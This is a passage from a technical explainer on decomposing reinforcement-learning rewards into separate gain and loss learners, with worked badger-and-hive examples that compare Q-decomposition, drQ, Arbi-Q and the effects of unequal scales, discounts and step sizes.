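Separately greedy learners fail because each one learns values that assume it will choose every later action. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, both learners instead learn values that assume the arbitrator will choose. The agent still has two learners with separate rewards and still sums their values, but each update uses the arbitrator's next action instead of the learner's own greedy one.

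One turn goes like this:

1. The arbitrator takes the action with the largest sum, or occasionally a random one so that the agent keeps exploring.
2. The agent receives a gain g and a loss ℓ and arrives in the next state.
3. The arbitrator chooses the next action, a′, in the same way. Both learners then update the value of the previous action, and both use their own value for a′ as the value of the future.

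Each learner therefore runs Sarsa on the action that the arbitrator chose. If the arbitrator enters the hive, the loss learner has to include the stings in its estimate, even though its own values favour leaving. In the same year, Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard proposed a similar method for agents with several goals.

### Why the learners report values

Having each learner send the arbitrator only its highest-valued action would be simpler, but the arbitrator could then miss a good compromise that neither learner ranks first. Suppose a piece of comb has fallen outside the hive, and the badger can take it for a gain of 7 and a loss of 1 from one sting.

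| Action | Gain | Loss | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Take the fallen comb | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain learner would recommend entering and the loss learner would recommend leaving. An arbitrator that chooses between those recommendations can never take the comb, which is worth three times as much as entering. Averaging the recommendations is no better. If one learner would steer a car left around a tree and the other would steer it right, averaging their steering would send the car into the tree.

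Rankings would include the comb, but they leave out how much each learner stands to gain or lose. If the piece of comb were worth only 1.5, with the same sting, both learners would still rank the three actions in the same order, but entering would be the best choice, with a total of 2 against 0.5 for the comb. So the arbitrator needs the values themselves, on a scale that both learners share.

### Why the agent reaches the best policy

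For a fixed policy, the difference D = Q_gain − Q_loss follows Sarsa's rule for the undivided reward whenever both learners use the same next action and step size. In Q-decomposition, the arbitrator's policy changes as the tables change, but the arbitrator bases its choices on D alone.

This agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Sarsa agent that learns from r with a single table, provided that the table starts with the same values as D and both agents explore using the same random numbers. In the first state, both agents have the same action values, so they choose the same action, receive the same total reward and reach the same next state. They then choose the same a′, so D changes by exactly as much as the single table does. The tables still match after the update, so the same argument applies at every later step.

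The two agents behave identically throughout learning, so anything proved about Sarsa also holds for the pair of learners, including that it converges to an optimal policy under suitable conditions. Once the arbitrator's choices have settled, each learner is predicting gains or losses for one fixed policy, so the separate tables become correct too.

The argument uses several conditions:

- **Full state.** Each learner must be able to tell apart all the situations in which the arbitrator might choose differently. A learner that sees less cannot predict those choices.
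- **One discount factor.** The future term in D is γQ_gain(s′, a′) − γQ_loss(s′, a′), which equals γD(s′, a′) only if both learners use the same γ.
- **Equal step sizes, which shrink over time.** With unequal steps, D no longer follows Sarsa's rule.
- **Exploration that fades out but never leaves any action untried for good.** Sarsa's values include the agent's own random moves.

Unequal step sizes can cause repeated bad choices even in a task with one decision. Suppose entering a hive brings a gain of 10 from honey and a loss of 12 from stings, so the badger should stay out. Both tables start at zero, and the badger enters once. If both step sizes are 0.5, the gain and loss estimates become 5 and 6, the net value is −1, and the badger stays out from then on. If the gain learner's step size is 0.5 and the loss learner's is 0.1, the estimates become 5 and 1.2, and the net value is 3.8. The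 badger then keeps returning, entering 18 times in all before the loss estimate exceeds the gain estimate. For any fixed behaviour, both tables would still eventually settle on the right values.

Exploration matters most near danger. At the three-cell bridge, where random-policy learning made the agent turn back although it could walk straight across, shared-action learning gives entering a value of 7.29 once exploration has stopped. If one move in ten is random, entering is worth about 5.1, and the agent still crosses. If half its moves are random, entering is worth about −1.7, so it turns back. Turning back is right only while the agent keeps moving this randomly.

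### The hive again

With separately greedy learning, the badger waited at the hive forever because the sum for waiting was 9. Under shared-action learning, the arbitrator's best action at the hive is to enter, so both learners use entering as the next action after a wait. The gain value of waiting is still 0.9 × 10 = 9, but its loss value is now 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The sum for waiting is therefore 1.8, which is less than the 2 for entering, so the badger enters.

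The other traps disappear for the same reason. For each one, the table gives the shared-action values of the action that used to tempt the badger.

| Task | Tempting action | Gain value | Loss value | Sum | Best action and its sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hive | Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | Enter, 2 |
| Hive in the rain | Wait | 9 | 8.2 | 0.8 | Enter, 2 |
| Berries or the bank | Slide down the bank | 0 | 5.4 | −5.4 | Eat the berries, 3 |
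| Path with nettles | Step back | 7.29 | 1.62 | 5.67 | Go forward, 7 |

At the bank, the gain value falls to 0, because the arbitrator would choose to leave through the brambles, so the badger would never reach the honey. On the path, the loss value now includes the nettles that the badger will cross after turning round.

A badger that is already frozen can also recover. Suppose it starts with the separately greedy tables, in which waiting has a gain value of 9 and a loss value of 0, and switches to shared-action updates with a step size of 0.5. It waits at first, since the sum for waiting is 9 and the sum for entering is 2. Separately greedy updates would leave the estimates for waiting unchanged. With shared-action updates, the action after each wait is another wait, so the gain learner moves its estimate halfway towards 0.9 times itself, which lowers it by 5%. After 30 waits the sum for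 waiting is about 1.93, and the badger enters. From then on, whenever exploration makes it wait, the gain learner moves its estimate towards 9 and the loss learner moves its estimate towards 7.2.

The loss values now depend on the honey. If a poorer comb worth 5 replaces the honey, entering is worth −3, the arbitrator leaves, and the loss value of waiting drops from 7.2 to 0, although the bees are as dangerous as ever. A shared-action loss learner predicts the harm this agent will meet when it acts on both gains and losses, not how dangerous each place is, so the agent has to relearn some loss values whenever its gains change.

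### Racing, scheduling and shared resources

Russell and Zimdars illustrate their results in two domains that require coordinating different behaviours. Laroche and colleagues describe these domains as racing and scheduling.

The separately greedy fault made the badger too reluctant to act, but when several parties share a resource, it can also make an agent take too much too soon. Suppose one manager runs two fishing boats on a pond for two seasons, with a learner for each boat's catch and γ = 0.9. Fishing hard in the first season brings each boat 10 but leaves so few fish that only one boat can go out in the second, when it catches 10. Fishing lightly brings each boat 7 in the first season and leaves enough fish for both to catch 10 in the second.

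| First season | Separately greedy sum | Shared-action sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fish hard | (10 + 9) + (10 + 9) = 38 | (10 + 9) + 10 = 29 |
| Fish lightly | (7 + 9) + (7 + 9) = 32 | (7 + 9) + (7 + 9) = 32 |

Each separately greedy learner assumes that its boat will be the one that goes out on the thin pond, so the manager overfishes. This is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource by each following their own interest. With shared-action learning, one learner learns that its boat will stay in harbour, and the manager fishes lightly.

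### Learning the best policy while exploring

Sarsa learns the values of the agent's own behaviour, including its random moves. At the hive, a badger that acts at random one turn in ten learns a gain value of 8.66 and a loss value of 6.93 for waiting, instead of 9 and 7.2. The choice is still right, but the learned values include the effect of random moves that the badger will no longer make after training.

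Juozapaitis and colleagues object to this because they want to use the values to explain what a trained agent does. Reducing the exploration doesn't solve their problem, because an explanation compares the chosen action with rejected ones, and the agent can learn accurate values for rejected actions only by trying them often.

Their alternative, adapted from an algorithm for teams of agents, is decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. Both learners still use one next action, but it is the best action according to the sum, whether or not the agent takes it:

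> a⁺ = the action b with the largest Q_gain(s′, b) − Q_loss(s′, b)
>
> Q_gain(s, a) ← Q_gain(s, a) + α [ g + γ Q_gain(s′, a⁺) − Q_gain(s, a) ]
>
> Q_loss(s, a) ← Q_loss(s, a) + α [ ℓ + γ Q_loss(s′, a⁺) − Q_loss(s, a) ]

Subtracting the loss update from the gain update gives

> D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b D(s′, b) − D(s, a) ]

This is Q-learning on the undivided reward, so D converges to Q\* under Q-learning's usual conditions. The learners can train on recorded experience or on data from an agent that explores heavily, because the update doesn't depend on the agent's next action.

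Laroche and colleagues reach the same result through planning. Their "empathic" learners each evaluate the arbitrator's current greedy policy for their own reward. Adding the learners' equations gives a future term of γ times the summed value of the arbitrator's choice, which is the action with the largest sum. The agent therefore adds the values before taking the maximum, whereas separately greedy learners each take a maximum before their values are added. The summed equation is the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is Q\*.

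#### Whether the separate tables also settle

The total converges, but an explanation also needs the gain and loss tables to be correct, which is harder to prove. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on each update shrinking the difference between any two versions of a table. This can fail for the separate gain and loss tables. Suppose eating the berries beside the hive is worth 2.1 and entering the hive is worth 2. Then a⁺ is to eat the berries, and the loss value of walking to the hive is 0. If a little bad luck lowers the estimate for the berries by 0.2, to 1.9, a⁺ switches to entering, and the loss learner's target for the walk jumps from 0 to 7.2.

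Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that these jumps do not prevent convergence. As the total D gets close to Q\*, its errors become too small to change which action is best. The shrinking property therefore holds after a finite number of updates, and each table converges to the right values for the optimal policy.

However, the reasoning holds only if there is a single best action. If the honey and the stings are both worth 8, entering and leaving both sum to 0, and tiny errors can keep switching a⁺ between them. The badger's return is the same either way, but the loss value of the walk could keep moving between 0 and 7.2, so anyone who reads it as an explanation would get different answers at different times.

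#### The treasure that an agent would not pick up

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods on Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10, and two treasures worth 1 and 15. They used γ = 0.99. Falling off a cliff, meeting the monster or taking a treasure ends the episode. The best route goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure. Each method had one simple network per reward type. The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate the true values exactly.

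Over five training runs, the drQ and Sarsa agents, which both learned from a shared next action, found the best route, and their separate values were almost exactly right. The separately greedy agent reached the cell directly below the larger treasure, then walked into the wall beside it until the episode ended.

Taking the treasure is worth 15 and ends the episode. Bumping into the wall has a treasure value of 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, because the treasure learner assumes that the agent will take the treasure on the next turn. The gold learner adds the value of the gold the agent could fetch instead, and if that is more than 0.15, bumping has the higher total. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly however long it learns.

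In the simulated moon landing, the two shared-action agents learned to land safely and consistently, while the separately greedy agent got steadily worse during training. Lunar landing is closer than Cliffworld to a split between gains and losses because several parts of its reward are pure penalties. Neither experiment, however, had exactly one gain learner and one loss learner.

### "Train them separately, then add them up"

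Q-decomposition trains a separate value for each part of the reward and adds the values to choose an action. Only some versions of this method make the agent behave as if it had trained on the total reward, and the hive example shows which ones.

| How the learners are trained | Sum for waiting | What the badger does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each practises alone, using Q-learning | 9 − 0 = 9 | Waits forever |
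| Each practises alone, using Sarsa | 9 − 0 = 9 | Waits forever |
| Both watch the same badger, but each uses its own favourite next action | 9 − 0 = 9 | Waits forever |
| Both use the arbitrator's next action | 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 | Enters |

Sarsa doesn't make gain and loss values safe to add if each learner trains alone. A gain learner controlling its own badger learns to enter, while a loss learner controlling its own badger learns to stay out, so their values are accurate but describe different policies. Sharing the same experience doesn't help if each learner's updates still assume that its own preferred action comes next. The method works only when the arbitrator picks the next action from the summed values and both learners use that action in their updates.

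Separately trained learners can still be a useful starting point. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* first combines the solutions to separate subtasks as they are, to get a usable policy at once, and then adapts them to the combined task. It can do the second step with data saved from the earlier training, without any new experience. The adaptation is what the short recipe leaves out. (The paper also ranks its subtasks by priority, which a plain sum cannot do, because a minor subtask with large enough rewards would override a major one.)

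### Logarithmic Q-learning

A logarithmic scale is another reason to keep gains and losses separate, and it raises the same question about the next action. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied why agents with a low γ tend to perform poorly. Action gaps are the differences in value between the best action and the others. They argue that the main problem is how much these gaps differ in size between states, and not, as is usually suspected, that a low γ makes them too small for a network to learn.

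Suppose honey worth 10 lies along a path and γ is 0.5. One step away from it, moving towards the honey is worth 10 and moving away is worth 2.5, a gap of 7.5. Ten steps away, the values are about 0.0195 and 0.0049, a gap of about 0.015. The gap next to the honey is 512 times larger, so training a network to reduce its largest errors does little to make the distant values accurate. In natural logarithms, both gaps are about 1.39, because moving away always divides the value by 4.

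Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so this method needs separate learners for gains and for the sizes of losses. Zero has no logarithm either, so each learner has to add a small constant before taking the logarithm. The agent converts both values back to the ordinary scale before subtracting the loss from the gain.

The learners must also average before they take logarithms. Suppose a hive holds honey worth 16 half the time and honey worth 1 otherwise, and the stings from entering are always a loss of 6. The average gain is 8.5, so entering is worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5. A gain learner that averaged the logarithms instead would get the logarithm of 4, so the sum would be 4 − 6 = −2 and the badger would stay out. The loss learner's value would be the same either way, because the stings never vary.

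Even with a perfect logarithmic scale, learners need a shared next action as much as ordinary ones do, because the scale changes how they store values but not which next action their updates use. At the original hive with γ = 0.5, separately greedy learners still value waiting at 5 − 0 = 5 and entering at 2, so the badger freezes. If both learners use the arbitrator's next action, waiting is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and the badger enters.

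### What the three assumptions do in Pac-Boy

A drawback of shared-action learning is that its values are complicated, because they depend on what an optimal agent will do. Laroche and colleagues measured how hard such values are to learn. On a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits, they calculated several exact values for each state: the number of moves on the fastest route through all the fruits, the best discounted return, and the sum of separately greedy values. They then trained identical networks to reproduce each of these from 1,000 examples, and had an agent move to whichever neighbouring cell its network rated highest.

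With exact values, the fastest route and the best return worked far better for choosing actions than the separately greedy sum. After training on only 1,000 examples, the order reversed. The network learned the separately greedy sum most easily, especially when it had a separate output for each fruit, followed by the best return and then the fastest route. Shared-action values add up to the best return, so this difficulty in learning is a drawback of using them.

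Laroche and colleagues compared the assumptions directly in Pac-Boy, their maze game in which the player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. Each position except the starting one holds a fruit with probability one half, so a game has 37.5 fruits on average, which is also the highest possible average score. The two ghosts move at random. A game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 moves. A player who moves at random scores about −80.

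The agent had a small gain learner for each possible fruit, which switched off once the fruit was gone, and a small loss learner for each ghost. A ghost learner's state consisted of the positions of the player and its ghost, which gave 5,776 combinations. The two ghost learners shared one table because their problems are identical. All the learners learned from the same moves, with a step size of 0.1, and the arbitrator added their values. Training lasted a million moves, in 50 blocks of 20,000, with 80 test games after each block.

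| Agent | γ | Result without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately greedy | 0.4 | Near-optimal, trained slightly faster and tended to finish about 20 moves sooner than shared-action |
| Separately greedy | 0.9 | Sat in the centre until a ghost came close, and barely beat linear Q-learning |
| Random-policy | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| Shared-action | 0.9 | Near-optimal after about 200,000 moves |
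| Deep Q-network with clipped rewards | | Far from optimal, sometimes hit by ghosts |
| Linear Q-learning | | Slightly worse than the frozen agent |

The last two rows are single learners trained on the total reward. The linear learner received the same 17,252 on-or-off features as the split agents, so extra information does not explain why the split agents did better. The deep network is a less fair comparison because reward clipping normally limits each reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping would make touching a ghost no worse than missing one fruit, which may be why the network kept running into ghosts.

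Judging from recorded games, Laroche and colleagues thought random-policy learning did worse than shared-action learning because the agent avoided ghosts so strongly, even from far away, that it could not reliably collect the last fruits. The hybrid agent had the same problem in Ms. Pac-Man.

The separately greedy agent with γ = 0.4 did as well as the shared-action learner and finished sooner, which weakens the case for shared-action learning. Its γ is above one third, the limit that rules out attractors in a maze with four directions. But an agent gets stuck in an attractor only if some action lets it stay there, such as bumping into a wall, and that leaves at most three useful directions. Laroche and colleagues therefore relax the limit to one half, which is above 0.4. Going to the nearest fruit is also close to the best plan in this maze, so a short-sighted agent gives up little reward.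 Near a ghost, a separately greedy loss learner assumes perfect control of the player's next moves, and the player has roughly that much control.

The two methods differed in how well they handled noisy rewards. Laroche and colleagues added random noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1, to every reward each learner received. This made the true values harder to estimate without changing them. The shared-action agent did better than the separately greedy one even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

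The reason is the low γ that the separately greedy agent needs. Suppose one fruit is left, eight moves away. With γ = 0.4, stepping towards it is worth about 0.0014 more than stepping away. With γ = 0.9, the difference is about 0.091. A learner with a step size of 0.1 never averages the noise away completely: fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves an error of about 0.0023 in each estimate, and noise of 0.1 leaves about 0.023. The separately greedy agent therefore loses sight of the fruit at the lower noise level, while the shared-action agent can still find it at the higher one. (Errors passed back from later estimates add to both figures, and they add more when γ is high.)

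The shared-action agent achieved these results without the method's guarantee. A fruit learner receives only the player's position and the state of its own fruit, which isn't enough to determine the arbitrator's next action, so it has to predict that action from partial information. Laroche and colleagues report that learning converged every time they tried it.

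## Where a shared arbitrator still fails: partial information, scales and discounting

Q-decomposition reaches the best policy because the difference between its two tables follows the update rule of a single learner trained on the whole reward. This requires both learners to receive the full state, measure reward in the same units, and use the same discount and learning rates. Most designs deliberately leave out part of the state so that the learners have less to learn.

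### Learners that receive only part of the state

Suppose a rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. As in Singh and Cohn's grid, the whole task has 15,625 states, but a learner that tracks only the food or only the wolf has 625. Sprague and Ballard (2003) designed modular Sarsa for tasks like this. It updates its learners as Q-decomposition does, except that each learner receives only its own part of the state.

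Sprague and Ballard objected that earlier methods found the best policy for each part of a task alone and then merged the policies, which may not work well together. Modular Sarsa learns each part while the agent does the whole task.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, report that modular Sarsa beat a single learner on the rabbit's task. They also list later uses in robot control, interactive stories and maintenance scheduling in the petroleum industry.

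Like the shared-action agent in Pac-Boy, the method loses the guarantee that learning will converge, because a learner that observes only the food cannot predict the choices of an arbitrator that also responds to the wolf. Laroche and colleagues note that Sprague and Ballard do not address this problem.

The hive example shows how learning can fail to settle. Suppose half of all hives hold honey worth 10 and the rest hold poor comb worth 5. Entering either kind brings a loss of 8 from stings. The gain learner receives the smell of the hive, which differs between the two kinds, but the loss learner receives only a signal that the badger is at a hive. With full information, the badger would enter the honey hives and leave the others.

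If the badger does behave that way, waiting a turn at a honey hive leads to stings, with a loss value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and waiting a turn at a poor hive leads to none. The loss learner has one entry for both, so if the badger waits equally often at each kind, that entry settles at the average, 3.6.

| Hive | Sum for entering | Sum for leaving | Correct sum for waiting | Learned sum for waiting |
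| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honey | 2 | 0 | 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 | 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 |
| Poor comb | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 3.6 = −3.6 |

The badger now waits at the honey hives. As with the frozen badger that switched to shared-action updates, repeated waiting shrinks both estimates. With a step size of 0.5, the sum for waiting falls to about 1.94 after 20 turns, so the badger enters. A few random waits at both kinds of hive then push the sum back above 2, and the badger returns to waiting. No pair of tables is stable, because the values learned from entering lead the badger to wait, and those learned from waiting lead it to enter.

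Telling the loss learner whether the hive smells of honey, which takes one extra bit, fixes this example. In general, a learner can safely ignore anything that affects neither its own rewards nor the arbitrator's later choices, such as the colour of the hive. This is consistent with Russell and Zimdars's statement that their method sometimes allows learners to use much smaller state spaces. But where food and danger are both present, the arbitrator's choices usually depend on both.

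Separately greedy learners don't have this problem, because their updates don't depend on the arbitrator. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem that such learners converge if each one's part of the state contains everything that affects its own future. In the hive example, however, they converge on the values that make the badger freeze.

Singh and Jaakkola prove that if a Q-learner observes only part of the state, and the long-run frequencies of its transitions and payoffs approach fixed values, it converges to the solution of an averaged problem built from those frequencies. The 3.6 in the table is an average of this kind. But at the hive, the frequencies depend on the badger's actions, which depend on the 3.6.

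Another remedy is to give the agent memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (2001) added actions that set and clear bits, which the agent could then read as part of its input. One of the two algorithms they explored was Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also passes each error back to earlier actions. They report that it has worked in practice when the agent cannot observe everything.

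#### When a learner has to wait for its turn to look

A learner can also lack information because the agent is looking elsewhere. In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, Sprague and Ballard simulated a person walking along a sidewalk with three learners: one for staying on the sidewalk, one for avoiding obstacles and one for picking up litter. Each learner's state had two numbers, such as the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. Every 0.3 seconds the agent turned left, turned right or went straight, according to a sum of the learners' values that they call approximate.

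Only one learner could observe its state at each step, while the other two relied on estimates that grew less certain. The agent calculated how much reward it could expect to lose by not knowing each learner's state, and let the learner with the largest expected loss observe. This earned 0.034 more reward per step than letting the learners take turns. The gain is small but not trivial, since walking at random earned 4.06 per step and an agent whose learners could all observe at once earned 5.04.

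The advantage shrank when the researchers blocked one third or two thirds of the looks. They suggest that the learned values were then less accurate because the learners had trained with perfect information, where the walker could always see.

### Rewards on different scales

An arbitrator that adds values also needs both learners to use the same units. Suppose two programmers each write one of the badger's learners, and the one who writes the loss learner measures stings on a scale ten times finer, so that a loss of 8 becomes 80. The values for entering the hive now sum to −70, and the badger leaves. Any scaling factor above 1.25 would make it leave, because 1.25 × 8 = 10, the value of the honey.

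Simpkins and Isbell tested this on the rabbit's grid. They want programmers to be able to reuse learners that other people wrote, much as they reuse other software. Each of their two learners received a reward at every step:

| Event | Food learner | Wolf learner | Sum | Sum with wolf rewards × 10 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rabbit eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
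| The wolf catches the rabbit | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

The last column gives the score used to compare agents. The agents were trained with γ = 0.9, and learning was stopped at regular intervals to measure the average score per step. Modular Sarsa scored clearly lower after the wolf learner's rewards were multiplied by ten.

The table shows why. In the original version, the sum is exactly 2.2 times the amount by which the score exceeds 0.5. When the task never ends, scaling all rewards and shifting them by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the original agent was pursuing the score itself. After the change, the penalty for being caught is ten times the reward for a meal, both measured relative to an ordinary step. The rabbit gives up food to stay away from the wolf, which is the right choice under the new rewards. The experiment therefore shows an agent pursuing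 the wrong goal, and better learning from the same rewards would not have helped.

#### An arbitrator that learns whom to follow

Simpkins and Isbell's solution, Arbi-Q, replaces the sum with a third learner, the arbitrator. At each step the arbitrator picks one of the other two learners, and the agent takes the action to which that learner assigns the highest value. The arbitrator then updates its estimate of the value of following that learner in that state, using a reward that the designer writes for the whole agent. The other two keep learning from their own rewards.

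At the hive, the gain learner's highest-valued action is to enter and the loss learner's is to leave. Entering earns 2 and leaving earns 0, so the arbitrator learns to follow the gain learner. Multiplying the sting losses in the loss learner's table by ten changes neither learner's highest-valued action, so the badger still enters.

In the experiments, Arbi-Q scored about as well as modular Sarsa did with matching reward scales, and its score did not drop when the wolf rewards were ten times larger. It worked equally well when the learners used Q-learning instead of Sarsa, since the arbitrator never adds their values. However, the arbitrator's reward was the test score, so Arbi-Q learned directly from the measure used to judge both agents, while the rescaled modular Sarsa agent had no access to it.

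This method has drawbacks that Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge. Someone has to write the overall reward, and if the arbitrator needs the full state, splitting the task saves much less. For the rabbit, the arbitrator's table has 15,625 × 2 entries, half as many as a single learner choosing among four actions would need. The agent can also never take an action that no learner ranks first, so it would miss the fallen comb outside the hive, a compromise that summing the values would find.

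Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 argument by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who apply Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to learners that share one body. With three or more actions, no way of combining the learners' preferences can satisfy all of these demands:

- it works for any set of learners;
- it chooses an action that every learner prefers;
- a third action has no influence on the choice between two others;
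- rescaling one learner's values changes nothing;
- no single learner always gets its way.

Adding values violates the fourth demand. Arbi-Q violates the last one, if the arbitrator itself counts as a learner.

#### Normalising each reward separately

A designer who doesn't trust the scales might divide each reward by its own spread. Some training methods for language models, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), make this easy. In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Each answer's update is weighted by its reward's difference from the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO has no separate value tables, but the reward often has several parts, such as one for a correct answer and one for correct formatting. The designer can normalise the total, or normalise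 each part and then add them.

In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, a preprint about models that process images and text, Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) claim a bound on the loss from normalising the parts of a reward separately instead of normalising their total. In their theorem, this loss shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. They assume a smooth training objective, limited noise, a limit on nested tool calls and reward parts between 0 and 1. None of these assumptions restricts how much the spreads of the parts can differ.

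A small example shows why that matters. Suppose a model answers a question in two ways, each half the time.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Normalised accuracy | Normalised format | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right but slightly untidy | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training on the total favours the right answer, but training on the separately normalised parts favours neither answer. Dividing each part by its spread makes a format difference of 0.1 count as much as the difference between right and wrong. If format had a slightly higher weight, the model would learn to answer wrongly. The result is the same whether the group has 4 answers or 4,000.

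Separate normalisation changes the weight of part k from w_k to w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of part k. The proof should bound the effect of this change, but instead it bounds a quantity that is always zero under the paper's own definitions. The claim that larger groups remove the loss therefore doesn't follow.

Adams and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied how well two reward parts agree. Separate training reached 83% of the joint result when the parts conflicted strongly, 94% when they were unrelated and 99.8% when they agreed almost fully. This trend is plausible, but the reported agreement values can't match their definition of agreement, which is the covariance of the weighted parts divided by the variance of the total. For two parts, this ratio reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the parts always rise and fall together by the same amount, but they report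 values as high as 0.71 for a two-part reward.

Separate normalisation also makes the weights drift during training. In one reported run that normalised the total, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 62% to 98%. For a yes-or-no check, the standard deviation would fall from about 0.48 to 0.14, so under separate normalisation the weight on formatting would have grown about 3.5 times. The rescaling in the Ms. Pac-Man agent had a similar side effect because it also discarded reward sizes.

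### Different discount factors for gains and losses

If the gain and loss learners use different discount factors, each learner's predictions can still be exact for a fixed policy, but the agent's judgement of the same plan changes as the plan's outcomes get closer.

Suppose the badger discounts gains with γ = 0.9 and losses with γ = 0.5, and the hive now has honey worth 10 and stings worth 12.

| When the badger evaluates entering | Gain value | Loss value | Sum |
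| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the hive | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| One step earlier | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Two steps earlier | 8.1 | 3 | 5.1 |

One step away, going to the hive and entering looks worthwhile, but at the hive the badger refuses to enter. If it follows its plan and walks past berries worth 1 on the way, it gets neither the berries nor the honey. At n steps from the hive, the sum for entering is positive if the loss is less than (0.9/0.5)ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ times the gain. Five steps away, the badger would plan to enter even if the loss from the stings were almost 19 times the gain from the honey.

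Swapping the discount factors reverses the error, so the badger never sets out for honey that it would take if it were already there. With the original stings of 8, entering is worth 2 on arrival, but one step earlier its value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.2.

Shared-action learning avoids the broken plan. Both learners learn that the arbitrator will leave the hive, so the walk there is worth 0 and the badger eats the berries. But the badger still cannot carry out the plan worth 3.

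#### Why no single policy is best

With one discount factor, some policy is best from every state at once. The value of walking to the hive is then γ times the value of being there, so the choice at the hive that is best on arrival is also best one step earlier. With two discount factors, the two judgements can differ:

| What the badger does at the hive | Value one step earlier | Value at the hive |
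| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 3 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

A stationary policy depends only on the present state, not on how long the agent has been acting. It must therefore assign a single behaviour to the hive, but entering is best from one state and leaving is best from the other.

Sometimes no stationary policy is best, even from a single starting state. Suppose the badger can wait at the hive. Entering after four turns of waiting is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 − 0.5⁴ × 12, or about 5.81, more than entering after any other number of turns. After one turn, however, the badger is at the same hive with the same options, so the best plan is again to wait four turns and then enter. If it always follows its latest plan, it never enters. A stationary policy can't depend on how many turns have passed. The best one enters at random with a chance of about 15% on each turn, which is worth about 3.25.

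The badger could keep to its first plan if the state included a clock. Its goal would then be an ordinary discounted one with γ = 0.9, in which a loss t steps after the start counts for (5/9)ᵗ of its size. After five steps, losses would count for about 5% of their size, so the badger would grow more reckless the longer it had been out, which a designer probably wouldn't want.

Unequal discounting can also keep shared-action learning from settling, even with full information. In the original hive, honey adds 10 and stings subtract 8, so entering is worth 2. If the badger always enters, waiting one turn first is worth 9 − 4 = 5, so it should wait. But if it always waits, waiting is worth 0, so it should enter. The badger therefore keeps switching, as it did when the loss learner couldn't smell the honey.

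### Different learning rates

The badger that kept returning to a bad hive learned faster from gains than from losses. Agents can also learn faster from losses. In both cases the tables have the same resting point as with equal step sizes, because multiplying an average error of zero by a larger step size still gives zero, but the path to that point changes. Let α_g be the gain learner's step size and α_l the loss learner's, and let both use the arbitrator's best next action. The difference between the tables, D, then changes by

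> α_g [ r + γ max_b D(s′, b) − D(s, a) ] − (α_l − α_g) × (the loss learner's error)

The first term is ordinary Q-learning on the undivided reward. The second is zero if the step sizes are equal or the loss learner's error is zero. Otherwise, it pushes D below what Q-learning would give whenever the loss learner has underestimated a loss.

Suppose the badger can only enter the hive or leave, with honey worth 10 and stings worth 8. Both tables start at zero. The gain learner's step size is 0.1 and the loss learner's is 0.5.

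| Times the badger has entered | Gain estimate | Loss estimate | Sum | Single learner with step size 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 7.75 | −3.65 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 8.15 | 8.00 | 0.15 | 1.63 |
| Without limit | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

After one visit, the badger with one learner enters every time. The badger with two learners stays out and has to enter 15 more times before the sum turns positive. If it acts at random one time in ten, it enters about once in 20 visits, so this takes about 300 visits. If it has stopped exploring, it never enters again.

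Because D strays from Q-learning's rule along the way, the proof that drQ converges doesn't cover agents with unequal step sizes.

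## Combining gain and loss values without a plain sum

Q-decomposition keeps the plain sum and changes what the learners learn. Other designs change how the arbitrator uses the two values. Two earlier tasks, both with γ = 0.9, are good tests of these designs because the plain sum of separately greedy values fails in both. At the bank, the badger passes up berries worth 3 and slides down to two bad exits. At the hive, it waits forever and never gets the honey worth 10, because entering also brings a loss of 8.

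### Loss values as a limit

A separately greedy loss learner predicts harm badly, but its value L(s, a) is exactly the harm that remains unavoidable after action a if harm avoidance takes over on the next step. An arbitrator can therefore set a limit on L, rule out every action that exceeds it, and take the remaining action with the largest gain value.

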